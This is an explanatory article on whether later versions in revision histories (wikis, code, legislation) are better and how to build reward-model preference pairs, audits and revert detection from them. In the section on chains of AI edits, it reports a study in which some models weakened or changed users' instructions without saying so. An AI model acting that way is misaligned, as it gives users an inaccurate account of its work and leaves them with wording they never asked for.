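# When a Later Revision Is Not an Improvement: Reading Revision Histories and Learning Rewards from Them

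## What revision histories record and why later versions are taken to be better

A revision history is the stored sequence of versions of a text, program or bill, usually with a note of who made each change and when. Wikis, code repositories and legislatures keep these histories for purposes such as undoing mistakes and tracing where a fault or a clause came from. Machine-learning researchers also use them to train models that score writing or code. When someone replaces one version with another, that is some evidence that they prefer the new one, and a large history holds millions of such replacements. These replacements can serve as training data provided that the later version really is better, a condition known as the later-is-better assumption.

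Here, a revision is one recorded change that turns one version into the next. The versions before and after a revision form an adjacent pair.

### Three kinds of record

When someone saves a wiki page, the software stores the full new version and keeps the old one. Wikipedia's *Help:Page history* (2004) explains that the page history lists each edit's date and time, the editor's username or IP address, and an optional summary, so some edits may have no stated reason. English Wikipedia has shown less about logged-out editors since November 2025. The Signpost (2025), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, reported that "temporary accounts" would hide these editors' IP addresses from nearly everyone except administrators and users with a special right. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* lists Spanish Wikipedia, Wikimedia Commons and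 Wikidata among the sites that made the change in the same two weeks.

Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* include a monthly release of revision, user and page events since 2001, which anyone can download free of copyright. Extra columns mark reverts (revisions that undo an earlier one) and the revisions they undid. A revert made today can change the entry for a revision from ten years ago, and only the last two releases stay online, so a dataset builder should note which release they used and keep a copy.

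A code repository stores commits, each a recorded change to one or more files, usually with an author and a message. A merge brings a set of commits into the main line of the project, and many projects require a review first. On the hosting site GitHub, the proposal under review is called a pull request. *Can Who-Edits-What Predict Edit Survival?* (Yardım, Kristof and colleagues, 2018) describes an older routine, used for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Developers mail a patch to a mailing list and revise it after comments. The maintainer for that part of the kernel may then accept it, and Linus Torvalds decides whether it goes into the next release. The main repository holds only the accepted patches. Rejected patches are in the mailing-list archives, and the researchers who matched the two sources could trace only 75% of the commits in Torvalds' repository back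 to a mailed patch. A repository on its own is therefore missing many of the rejected versions.

For a bill, the record consists of the introduced text, the amendments (proposed or adopted changes), the votes and the enacted text. In the European Union, the Commission drafts a proposal, a parliamentary committee votes on amendments to it, the whole Parliament votes on the result, and the Council of Ministers accepts that text or amends it again. For *War of Words*, Kristof, Grossglauser and Thiran (2020) collected 449,493 edits that members of the Parliament proposed over ten years. The Parliament does not publish votes on single edits, so they counted an edit as accepted if it appeared in the committee's final text. The Parliament also publishes all the edits to a file together, which hides the order in which members wrote them. The record of a bill therefore has a first and a last text,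 but between them it has competing amendments, often to the same sentence, rather than a sequence of versions.

### Preference pairs, reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A preference pair is two versions plus a label that marks the preferred one. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any text a single score, and developers use the score to train another model or to choose among its outputs. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model:

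P(y beats x) = σ(r(y) − r(x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x) and r(y) are the scores of the older version x and the newer version y. If x scores 0.5 and y scores 1.5, the gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives y a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. Only the difference matters, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so scores of 10.5 and 11.5 would also give 73%.

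Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data probable. The penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled winner. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the label favours y and 1.31 if it favours x. In that second case, training raises the score of x and lowers the score of y, even if the label is wrong. The formula does not include the reason for the preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends the model for its simple loss but warns that it does not capture every source of variation in preferences.

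With a revision history, the researcher infers which text is preferred from the order of the versions, because nobody has compared them as a person would for an ordinary preference dataset. The method depends entirely on this inference.

### Three forms of the assumption

The assumption comes in three forms, and people who rely on it do not always say which one they mean.

- **Stepwise:** each version is better than its predecessor. Skitalinskaya, Klaff and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Learning From Revisions*, state this outright as their hypothesis about Kialo, a debating site where users suggest rewordings of each other's claims.
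- **Endpoint:** the last version is better than the first, whatever happened on the way.
- **Survival:** what later editors kept is better than what they removed.

Take a history of four versions, v1 to v4, and write the preferred version first.

| Form | Pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, adjacent pairs only | v2 > v1, v3 > v2, v4 > v3 | 3 |
| Stepwise, with "better" treated as transitive | the same, plus v3 > v1, v4 > v2, v4 > v1 | 6 |
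| Endpoint | v4 > v1 | 1 |
| Survival | depends on which changes last | varies |

Transitivity here means that if v2 beats v1 and v3 beats v2, then v3 beats v1. A history of n versions has n − 1 adjacent pairs, but transitivity raises the total to n(n − 1)/2. A page with 501 versions therefore gives 500 adjacent pairs or 125,250 pairs in all. Unless the builder caps the number of pairs per page, a few heavily revised pages will dominate the dataset.

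The survival form needs a measure of how much of a change lasts. Yardım and colleagues use the edit distance d(a, b), the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn text a into text b. They score the edit that produced version k from the standpoint of the page ℓ revisions later:

q = 1/2 + [d(v(k−1), v(k+ℓ)) − d(v(k), v(k+ℓ))] / [2 · d(v(k−1), v(k))]

An edit scores 1 against a later revision that keeps the whole change and 0 against one that has gone back to the text before the edit. The edit's overall score is the average over the next ten revisions, or over all later revisions if there are fewer than ten.

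An invented example shows how much the forms can differ. Suppose v2 adds a sentence about a town's bridge, v3 inserts an insult, and v4 deletes the insult, which makes it identical to v2. The endpoint form gives v4 > v1, which is right. The survival measure gives 1 to the sentence about the bridge and 0 to the insult, but it can't score the deletion yet because no revision has followed it. The adjacent pairs include v3 > v2, which is wrong, and v4 > v3, which is right. Since v2 and v4 are the same text, no set of scores can satisfy both labels, and Bradley–Terry training on those two pairs fits them best by scoring the insulting and clean versions equally. The transitive pairs add v3 > v1, which is also wrong, and v4 > v2, which ranks a text above an identical one.

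### Why people make the assumption

There are good reasons to assume that later versions are better. One is that people edit on purpose. An editor has usually read the old version, found a fault in it and written an alternative, which takes more thought than many paid annotators give to a comparison. The categories in research on edit intentions reflect this. *Making Revisions Understandable*, a 2026 survey, sets out a common scheme with surface edits for fluency and formatting, and meaning-changing edits that elaborate, verify or simplify, nearly all of which are kinds of repair. On Kialo, 92% of labeled revisions are marked as clarifications, typo or grammar corrections, or corrected or added links.

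Translation is perhaps the clearest case in which a later version can be taken as better. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) treats a person's correction of a machine translation as preferred to the machine's draft. The corrector's only job is to improve that draft, so there is little other reason to change it.

Many systems also filter changes before they take effect. Kialo's moderators approve or reject each suggestion. Linux reviewers and maintainers accepted about 34% of 619,419 patches from 2005 to 2012, according to Yardım and colleagues. Committees of the European Parliament accepted 37.7% of proposed edits in the 2009–2014 term and 25.7% in the next. How informative acceptance is depends on the criterion, though. A kernel maintainer checks, among other things, whether the patch works, while a committee vote shows that a majority wanted the wording.

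The filter has become more important for code because AI agents now draft a growing share of proposals. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports from GitHub's figures that agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Any human preference in those changes lies mostly in the decision to merge.

Wikipedia publishes almost every edit at once and relies on other editors to undo the bad ones. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, Wikimedia's xcollazo (2026) queried all the foundation's wikis and found about 467 million revisions that a later edit had cancelled by restoring an exact earlier version. About 55% were cancelled within 48 hours, but 13% were cancelled only after more than a year, so a worse version can remain the latest one for a long time. However, an undone edit was not necessarily bad, as *StRE*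 (2019), a study of edit quality on Wikipedia, notes.

Another reason to use revision histories is that human comparisons cost money. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used public data, including reverted Wikipedia vandalism, to reduce the number of human comparisons needed. Revision data is also plentiful. The query by xcollazo counted about 8.06 billion revisions on all Wikimedia wikis, including about 1.34 billion on English Wikipedia, and GitHub recorded 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to September 2026.

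Skitalinskaya and colleagues stress another advantage of revision pairs. Two versions of the same claim share a topic and a stance, so a judge's opinion of the topic affects the comparison less than it would with two unrelated texts. Before testing their hypothesis that later versions are better, they removed pairs in which the meaning had changed. Two of the researchers then judged 315 pairs sampled from the remainder and found the later version better in 93% of them.

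### What else can cause a revision

All of these reasons concern revisions meant to improve the text, but some revisions have other causes. Vandals edit pages to damage them. In a dispute, two editors each sincerely prefer their own wording, and the later version belongs to whoever edited last. When a rule changes, editors may reformat dates on thousands of pages, or a programming team may reindent all its files, even though the old versions were good under the old rule.

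A bargain produces a text that enough people could accept, which may be nobody's favourite. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) explains that EU law usually needs majorities in both the Parliament and the Council for one particular version. Kristof and colleagues model the contest between amendments with a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula, but they assign the strength scores to the politicians who propose the edits. The same mathematics can rank texts by quality or people by influence, and a researcher cannot tell from the fit alone which of the two the scores measure.

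The remaining cause is change in the world, which can make a correct sentence out of date. Suppose an article gives a city's population as 410,000 in 2015, and ten years later an editor changes the figure to 432,000. Both figures were correct when they were written. The same thing happens to a program when the next release of a library removes a function it calls, and to a statute when a ministry it names merges with another.

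For such a pair, which sentence is better depends on the time of reading, t. The older sentence was better in 2015 and the newer one is better now, so the score would have to be r(y, t). A reward model that isn't given t cannot learn this dependence. It can only learn surface traces of updating, such as larger population figures, later years, newer names or "was" in place of "is", and it may then reward them in texts where they are false.

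Blind comparison, in which the judge does not know which version came later, does not help when a revision only updates a fact that has changed. A judge who checks the facts today will pick the updated sentence, and the pair will count as an improvement even though the earlier author made no error. It helps to also ask the judge whether the earlier version was correct when its author saved it. If it was, and the revision only updates it, the pair does not belong in a dataset about writing quality. A developer who wants the reward model to score current information higher can keep the pair and include the date in the input.

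Updates are fairly easy to find, at least in bulk, because they tend to change only a number, a name, an office or a tense, and similar ones appear on many pages soon after an election or a census. Edit labels are less helpful for finding them. The scheme in *Making Revisions Understandable* has no separate category for updates. The nearest one, verification, covers corrections of factual errors, but the old sentence had no such error when its author wrote it.

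## How often the later version is better: direct tests

The simplest way to test whether later versions are better is to show people both versions of a text and ask which is better. Two studies did this. On Kialo, judges preferred the later version in 93% of pairs. On wikiHow, a site of how-to guides that its users edit, judges who did not know which version came later preferred the revised sentence in fewer than half of the pairs, and rated the two versions equally good in most of the rest. In both studies, the judges rarely agreed that a revision had made the text worse.

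### wikiHow sentences, with the order hidden

In *What Can We Learn from Noun Substitutions in Revision Histories?*, Anthonio and Roth (2020) tested the assumption that each revised sentence is better than its predecessor. They had relied on this assumption in earlier work to model improvements in wikiHow guides.

For the test, they took only the first and last versions of each sentence. They kept pairs of equal length that differed only in their nouns, such as a change from "school" to "university" in a guide to getting a banking job, and only if a database of paraphrases listed the two nouns together. This left 54,182 pairs, and they drew 499 at random from the roughly one-tenth set aside for development.

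Two graduate students with expertise in linguistics judged the pairs. They saw the sentences in each pair in random order and could click a button to read the surrounding text. They could choose either sentence or "equally good", and nobody told them what "better" should mean.

| | Annotator 2: revised better | Annotator 2: equally good | Annotator 2: original better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
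| **Annotator 1: revised better** | 153 | 65 | 7 | 225 |
| **Annotator 1: equally good** | 35 | 142 | 30 | 207 |
| **Annotator 1: original better** | 16 | 32 | 19 | 67 |
| **Total** | 204 | 239 | 56 | 499 |

Both annotators chose the revised sentence in 153 pairs, called the pair equal in 142 and chose the original in 19. They disagreed on the other 185, but they chose opposite sentences in only 23 of those. In the remaining 162, one annotator had a preference and the other did not.

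In the same table, how often the revision is better depends on which pairs are counted. Leaving out ties, Annotator 1 favored the revision in 225 of 292 pairs (77%) and Annotator 2 in 204 of 260 (78%). Among only the pairs in which both picked the same winner, the revision won 153 of 172 (89%). But both annotators saw an improvement in only 31% of all the pairs. The 31% matters for training data built from the order of versions, because such data would count the newer sentence as the winner in every pair, including the 142 that both annotators called equal.

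Raw agreement between the annotators was 63%, but some of that would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each annotator had used each label as often as they actually did, but assigned the labels at random. Here it is about 40%, so κ = (0.629 − 0.398) / (1 − 0.398) = 0.38. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Anthonio and Roth call their result "fair".

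In 88 of the 153 pairs where both annotators preferred the revision, it fixed a spelling mistake, a wrong inflection or a misused word. The others mostly replaced a noun with a more specific one ("stuff" with "content") or a more usual one ("cooking powder" with "baking powder"). In four of the 19 pairs where both preferred the original, the revision had introduced a language error. Without those four pairs and the 88 corrections, 222 agreed pairs remain, and the annotators judged 64% of them equal. So when a noun substitution does not fix an error, annotators are most likely to judge that it makes no difference.

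Most of the ties were between synonyms such as "pictures" and "photos", and 26 were between regional spellings. Nine were between opposites, such as "left" and "right". In a set of instructions, "turn left" and "turn right" are unlikely to be equally good, but someone who has never done the task can't tell which is correct, so some of the revisions judged equally good were probably real corrections or real mistakes.

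Anthonio and Roth also trained a classifier to pick out the revised sentence, and it was right for nearly 70% of the development pairs. If the annotators had broken ties by coin toss, they would have picked the revision about 65% of the time, so the classifier identified the later sentence at least as well as their judgments of quality did. This may be because it learned some habits of wikiHow's editors, such as a preferred spelling, that readers do not see as improvements. It recognized only 59 of the 153 improvements in the agreed verdicts, and 46 of those 59 were language repairs.

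### Kialo claims and student essays

In the study by Skitalinskaya and colleagues, two researchers judged 315 revisions. They rated 292 as improvements, 8 as neutral and 6 as harmful, and disagreed on the other 9. Their kappa was 0.75, about twice the wikiHow figure.

They judged whether each revision raised, lowered or did not affect the claim's quality, so they presumably knew which version was newer. They also had a stake in the answer, since their whole dataset depended on the hypothesis that revisions improve claims. Both facts could have made them more likely to choose "improved" in doubtful cases, though neither means that they judged badly.

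The 93% may be too high for the dataset as a whole, because a link to a source is an easy improvement to recognize and links were overrepresented in the sample. The sample had 120 clarifications, 100 corrections of typos or grammar, and 95 corrected or added links. Links made up 30% of the sample, but under 9% of the pairs in the full dataset carry that label. About a quarter of the full dataset has no label.

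Skitalinskaya and colleagues conclude that revisions on Kialo mainly improve the general form of a claim. One of the researchers marked which of 15 aspects of argument quality each revision had improved. Added links were associated with better support for the claim, and grammar corrections were associated with clarity. The revisions had little connection with credibility or emotional appeal. A model trained on them might learn to prefer well-phrased claims with sources, but there is less reason to expect it to learn which claims are persuasive.

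In an earlier study, *Annotation and Classification of Sentence-Level Revision Improvement*, Afrin and Litman (2018) took 940 sentence pairs from 60 student essays, each with three drafts. According to Anthonio and Roth, seven annotators saw the original and the revised sentence, knew which was which, and labeled the revision "Better" or "Not Better" using a short set of guidelines. "Not Better" covered both harmful and neutral changes, so the labels don't distinguish between them.

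Agreement was low: Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.20 over all the annotations and 0.26 with majority voting. Knowing the order may well bias judges, as Anthonio and Roth suggest, but it did not make these judges agree.

### Why the results differ

The 93% is probably high partly because it covers only edits that Kialo's moderators had approved. It would therefore be a poor guide to a site like Wikipedia, where edits appear before anyone checks them.

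The types of edit also differ. Almost two thirds of the Kialo sample consisted of grammar corrections and links. The wikiHow study used only noun substitutions, excluding added or deleted sentences and new sources. Its 31% is therefore a reason for caution about small wording changes, but not an estimate for wikiHow as a whole.

Whether the judges knew which version came later could also explain part of the large gap in ties, which were 3% of the Kialo pairs and between 41% and 48% of the wikiHow pairs, depending on the annotator. Someone who knows that a change was meant as an improvement can look for the reason behind it and give the editor credit, while a blind judge who sees only "photos" and "pictures" has no prompt to do so.

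The published numbers do not show how much each of these contributes. To find out, a researcher could give the same Kialo pairs to two groups of judges and tell only one group which version came later. Until then, I would treat 93% as an optimistic figure for moderated, well-labeled edits.

### Versions several revisions apart

If each revision helps a little, versions that are further apart should be easier to rank. When Skitalinskaya and colleagues tested this, their best model picked the later claim 76.2% of the time when one revision separated the two versions. Accuracy rose to 81.0% at four revisions, then fell to 79.5% at five and 74.9% at six or more.

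The rise is consistent with improvements adding up, but the test always counted the later version as correct, so accuracy measures how easily the model can tell which version came later. Any habit of Kialo's editors that builds up over several revisions would also make this easier, whether or not it improves the claim.

The researchers suggest that the fall at long distances may be due to the small number of cases. People may also revise a claim six or more times because they disagree about it, in which case the later versions would not be steadily better. Adding the more distant pairs to the training data made little difference to accuracy.

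The wikiHow study compared first and last versions, so it tested the endpoint form of the assumption, while the Kialo study tested something closer to the stepwise form. Neither study had people compare versions of the same text that were increasingly far apart in its revision history.

### Chains of AI edits

Humans edited all of these texts. An AI model may make a requested change to a document but damage something else in it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, to measure this damage over long chains of edits.

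The method is to ask a model to make a change and then reverse it. In one example, the model splits an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original. The model does each step in a new session, with no memory of the earlier ones. Ten of these round trips make a chain of 20 edits.

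The benchmark covers 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, and uses real documents. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the content and compares it with the original. The recipe program gives 40% of the score to ingredients, 40% to steps and 20% to tips. It ignores a change from 200 g to 0.2 kg of butter but penalizes a change from 200 g to 800 g.

In a test of 19 models, the three best lost an average of about 25% of the content after 20 edits. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%.

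| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

Most of the decline in these averages came from sudden drops. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points, and these failures account for about 80% of the total loss. By the end of the chain, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had included at least one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models more often altered it in place, which is harder for a reader to notice.

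A small sample of pairs of adjacent versions could therefore look fine while the document as a whole is getting worse, because most steps do little harm and a judge looking at the requested change may not notice a wrong number elsewhere. Also comparing the latest version with the first gives a better chance of catching the decline.

Several conditions affected the size of the loss. GPT 5.4 ended with 91.4% of the content for documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) but only 59.9% for documents of about 10,000. Its final score in the main test was 71.5%. Removing irrelevant files from its input raised that score to 77.8%, while giving it basic tools for handling files and running code lowered it to 68.3%. The main exception was Python files, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

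DELEGATE-52 measures only how well a model preserves content. The ideal final document is identical to the first, so a later version can at best tie with the original. The benchmark excludes requests such as "improve the writing style" because they have no exact reversal. A real edit might do enough good to outweigh some accidental damage, but DELEGATE-52 does not measure how often that happens.

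The researchers made a similar point in a later Microsoft note, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test that does not measure task success or user satisfaction. They put the loss at roughly 19–34% for strong models and under 1% for Python. They add that their tool setup was simple and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks between steps.

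The scores are also for models available by spring 2026, and newer ones may do much better. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o kept only 14.7% of the content, compared with 71.5% for GPT 5.4 from March 2026. The 25% therefore describes the best models at that time and is not a reliable estimate for current ones.

In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 newer models 145 business tasks, such as drafting payment terms or updating an internal programming interface, and counted how often they weakened or changed the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. If a user saves such a draft without noticing the change, the revision history will contain wording the user never asked for, which a dataset builder may mistake for the user's preference.

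A second attempt by the same model is not reliably better either. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) had models answer questions and then revise their answers. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. Both drops are small, and the first is within normal variation between runs, but neither model showed an improvement. A dataset that labels a model's second draft as the winner needs other evidence for that label.

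To limit accidental damage, *RevGuard* (2026) specifies in advance what the model may change and what it must preserve, in a contract tied to a particular version of the document. If a revision history included such contracts, an auditor could check each edit against its stated purpose.

### How to run a blind audit

The published figures vary too much to use any one of them for a new dataset. Having people judge a sample of that dataset's own pairs is safer, and a few hundred pairs are enough for a useful estimate.

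**Draw the sample by edit type.** Sort the pairs into types such as spelling, rewording and changes of content, then sample at random within each type. This guarantees enough examples of the rarer types, but the overall result must then weight each type by its share of the dataset. Here is an invented example:

| Edit type | Share of dataset | Pairs judged | Later version better |
|---|---|---|---|
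| Spelling and grammar | 60% | 100 | 95 |
| Rewording | 30% | 100 | 60 |
| Change of content | 10% | 100 | 50 |

The weighted result is 0.6 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 80%. The simple average would be 68%, which is too low because it gives the rare types too much weight. The results for each type are often more useful than the total. In this example, the spelling pairs look safe to use, but when the content changes, the order is weak evidence of which version is better.

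It is best to take only one pair from each page or document. Ten pairs from the same page may all reflect one editor's habits, so they provide less evidence than ten pairs from different pages.

A direct test should hide which version came later. The later version should appear on the left or right at random, with dates, usernames and edit summaries removed. Red and green highlighting also reveals the order, so the differences should be marked in a single color. Both versions should appear with the same surrounding text. The wikiHow study used the text around the original sentence, which could favor the original if an editor had changed the neighboring sentences too. Some clues will remain, since most people will guess that a version with a typo came first.

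**Judges need "equal" and "can't tell" options.** Without "equal", judges have to pick a winner even when they have no preference, so ties get recorded as meaningless wins and losses. "Can't tell" is for cases such as a choice between "left" and "right", where the answer depends on a fact the judge doesn't know. Those pairs can go to someone who knows the subject.

At least two people who did not build the dataset should judge every pair independently and record their answers before discussing them. The study should report both kappa and raw agreement, along with the full counts of better, equal, worse and disputed pairs, so that readers can recalculate the results without ties. Some pairs have no clear winner, so low agreement does not always mean that the judges were careless.

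**Choose the sample size from the precision needed.** For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of pairs in which the later version is better and n is the number of pairs. For 315 pairs and a result of 93%, this gives 2.8 percentage points, or about ±3. For a result of 50% the margin would be ±5.5 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. With only 100 pairs of one edit type and a result of 80%, the margin is about ±8, which is enough to spot a bad category but not to compare two similar ones.

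Estimating how often revisions do rare damage requires a larger sample. The Kialo judges found 6 harmful revisions in 315, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 4%. If an audit of 100 pairs finds no harmful revisions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. These margins cover only random sampling error. A larger sample does not correct for judges who know which version came later or for a sample that leaves out the difficult edits.

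## Vandalism and reverts: when the older text is the better one

Vandalism is the clearest case of a later version that is worse than the one before. It is fairly easy to find because someone usually restores the old text, so the same text appears twice in the history. Dataset builders can get good labels by looking for these repeats. Labeling every step as an improvement would produce contradictory labels, with the original text marked as both worse and better than the vandalized version.

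### Finding the reverts

The usual way to find reverts is to compare the hashes of whole versions. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and identical texts always give the same string. In *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011) define revision j as a revert of revision i if j has the same text as revision i − 1. So revision 9 undid revision 8 if its text matches revision 7, and a later match, say at revision 12, would undo everything from 8 to 11.

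Wikimedia's public data include a hash for each version, and free software can match these hashes to find reverts. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018), a study of bots that undo each other's edits, used a library called mwreverts and kept only the last undone revision for each revert. *Wiki-Reliability* (2021), a dataset of articles with quality warnings, cites an estimate that hash matching finds 94% of reverts.

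Detecting reverts by looking for identical versions of a page misses partial reverts. Suppose a vandal adds an insult to an article, the next editor corrects a date in another paragraph, and a third editor deletes the insult but keeps the new date. The third editor has undone the vandalism, but no two versions of the page are identical. *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014) discusses this as the "distant revert problem" and suggests that such reverts may be weaker signs of conflict.

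Hash matching can also find reverts that never happened. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate Time to Revert data in the datalake*, a commenter describes two such errors in Wikimedia's data. Moving or protecting a page adds an entry with unchanged text, and these entries were wrongly marked as reverts. On another page, two revisions three months apart had no hash, and the blanks matched, so every edit between them counted as reverted. The same thing can happen if two vandals empty a page a year apart, since all empty pages have the same hash. Limiting how far back to search prevents most of these errors but misses some late repairs.

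A second method is to read the edit summaries, where people often write "revert" or "undid". MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, now tags many reverts automatically. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia* recommends checking the tags for undo, rollback and manual revert alongside the hash fields. Summaries are less complete than hashes because many editors leave them blank. A vandal can also write "reverting vandalism" in the summary of any edit.

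Sumi and colleagues compared text matching with edit summaries as ways to find reverts in 40 articles, half of them chosen for being controversial. Their counts add up to about 33,500 reverts. Both methods found 73% of these, only text matching found 21%, and only the summaries found the other 7%. But on the article about the Gaza war, 41% of the reverts appeared only in the summaries, so text matching alone can miss many reverts on a disputed page.

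The third method tracks individual words. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) gives every word and punctuation mark in English Wikipedia's articles an ID, then records the revision that added it and any that deleted or restored it. The program looks for paragraphs and sentences that reappear unchanged and uses an ordinary text comparison for the rest. In the example of the insult and the date, it would show that the third editor removed every word the vandal had added.

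Across 451 million revisions up to October 2016, word tracking showed that 14.8% of revisions fully undid an earlier one, compared with 8.9% by hash matching. The two methods also gave different results for which edit an editor had undone. Of the pairs of reverting and reverted revisions found by hash matching, 73% were full reverts by word tracking, 13% were partial reverts, and the rest were not reverts.

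Word tracking has the opposite weakness to hash matching, because it counts too many edits as reverts. By its definition, half of all revisions partly undid another one, since replacing a single old word counts as a partial revert. Flöck and colleagues warn that their figures include everything from minor corrections to fights with vandals. The method also ignores capitalization, and processing English Wikipedia took about 25 days on a 20-core server. For preference pairs, I'd start with hashes and tags, and track words only on pages where partial reverts are likely to matter.

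### How many edits people undo, and how fast

The share of reverted edits varies a lot between languages. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* has counts for many smaller and medium-sized Wikipedias, and for German and Japanese, from August 2024 to mid-2025. The counts exclude the reverts themselves but include the edits they undid. The last column shows how many of the reverted edits Wikimedia's revert-risk model would flag at a setting where it also flags 15% of unreverted edits.

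| Wikipedia | Edits | Reverted | Reverted edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3,381,092 | 4.0% | 80% |
| Japanese | 2,072,019 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Vietnamese | 392,368 | 5.3% | 85% |
| Malay | 116,344 | 7.6% | 30% |
| Lithuanian | 108,931 | 4.5% | 97% |
| Hindi | 62,611 | 12.7% | 57% |

The count by xcollazo gives a similar overall picture: later edits had cancelled about 6% of revisions on all Wikimedia wikis.

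Vandalism is a much smaller share, though recent figures for it are hard to find because the data record reverts, not motives. The nearest substitute is a count of edits that a model scores as low quality. Pablo (2025), in *Stats for election-related articles and edits (EU / India)*, reported such counts for pages about two 2024 elections. On English Wikipedia's pages about the Indian election, editors reverted 19% of edits, but the model scored under 1% as low quality. For the European election, the figures were 8% and 0.7%. Both sets of pages attract more dispute than a typical article, and the model may miss subtle vandalism. Even so, most of the reverted edits there were probably not obvious damage.

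Edits by unregistered people are reverted far more often than edits by registered editors. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) collected edits from the first half of 2022 in 47 languages, leaving out bots and new pages. Most edits by unregistered people stood, but 28% were reverted, either by other editors or by the people who had made them. The rate for all edits was only 8%, which implies about 4% for registered editors.

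These differences probably still hold now that temporary accounts have replaced visible IP addresses. *Investigate the overall effects of the Temp Accounts minor pilot deployment*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, found no significant change in the revert rate of logged-out editors on the first wikis to switch. Their share of edits on English Wikipedia did not change significantly either, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. However, a program that recognizes unregistered editors by their IP addresses will miss them after the switch.

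Registered editors range from newcomers to people with a hundred thousand edits. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Baseline*, Wikimedia staff defined vandalism as an article edit that another editor reverted within 12 hours, made by someone with fewer than 15 edits whose first edit was less than 48 hours earlier. Some wikis automatically mark edits by trusted, experienced editors as reviewed, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *[WE1.5.3] Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement* reports that these edits generally have very low revert-risk scores. When two established editors repeatedly revert each other, they are more likely to be disagreeing than vandalizing.

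Obvious damage doesn't last long. On the English election pages, the median time to revert a low-quality edit was one to three minutes, compared with two to five hours for all reverted edits. On Hindi Wikipedia, which had no bot reverting these edits, the median for low-quality edits was two hours. Cobb (2009) had already put the median for vandalism on English Wikipedia at four minutes, but also found subtle cases that lasted for months or years.

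### Software that looks for damage

Filters block some vandalism before publication, so it never reaches the history. Bots undo some of the rest within seconds, patrollers who watch recent changes catch more within minutes, and readers and editors find what remains by chance.

ClueBot NG, the best-known bot on English Wikipedia, scores each edit with a neural network and reverts those that score above a threshold. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* page, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At an older setting of 0.25%, it caught about 55%.

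With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, far more than one in a thousand of the bot's reverts can be wrong. Suppose the rate is the share of good edits that the bot reverts, and that the bot catches 40% of vandalism. If 1% of 100,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would correctly undo 400 edits and wrongly undo 99, so about a fifth of its reverts would be mistakes. If 4% were vandalism, it would correctly undo 1,600 and wrongly undo 96, so about 6% would be mistakes. Anyone who uses bot reverts as labels needs to know the share of reverts that are mistakes.

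Wikimedia's own bot, Automoderator, reverts edits based on scores from a revert-risk model. Staff estimate on Wikimedia Phabricator that its false-positive rate is about 1% at one setting. They propose to approximate this rate by counting how often someone other than the original editor undoes a bot's revert, so the figure is not comparable with ClueBot NG's 0.1%.

In the multilingual revert-risk model by Trokhymovych and colleagues, four language models first score the inserted text, the removed text, the changed text and the page title. A second model combines these scores with the size and type of the edit, the language and information about the editor, and outputs the probability that someone will revert the edit. It therefore predicts what editors will do, which is not quite the same as whether the edit is bad.

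Given one reverted edit and one that stood, the best version of the model ranks the reverted one as riskier 88% of the time, compared with 84% for ORES, the older Wikimedia system, and 75% for a rule that flags every unregistered editor. When the new model is set to catch three quarters of reverted edits, only 28% of the edits it flags were reverted, so it is much better at choosing edits for a person to check than at labeling them on its own.

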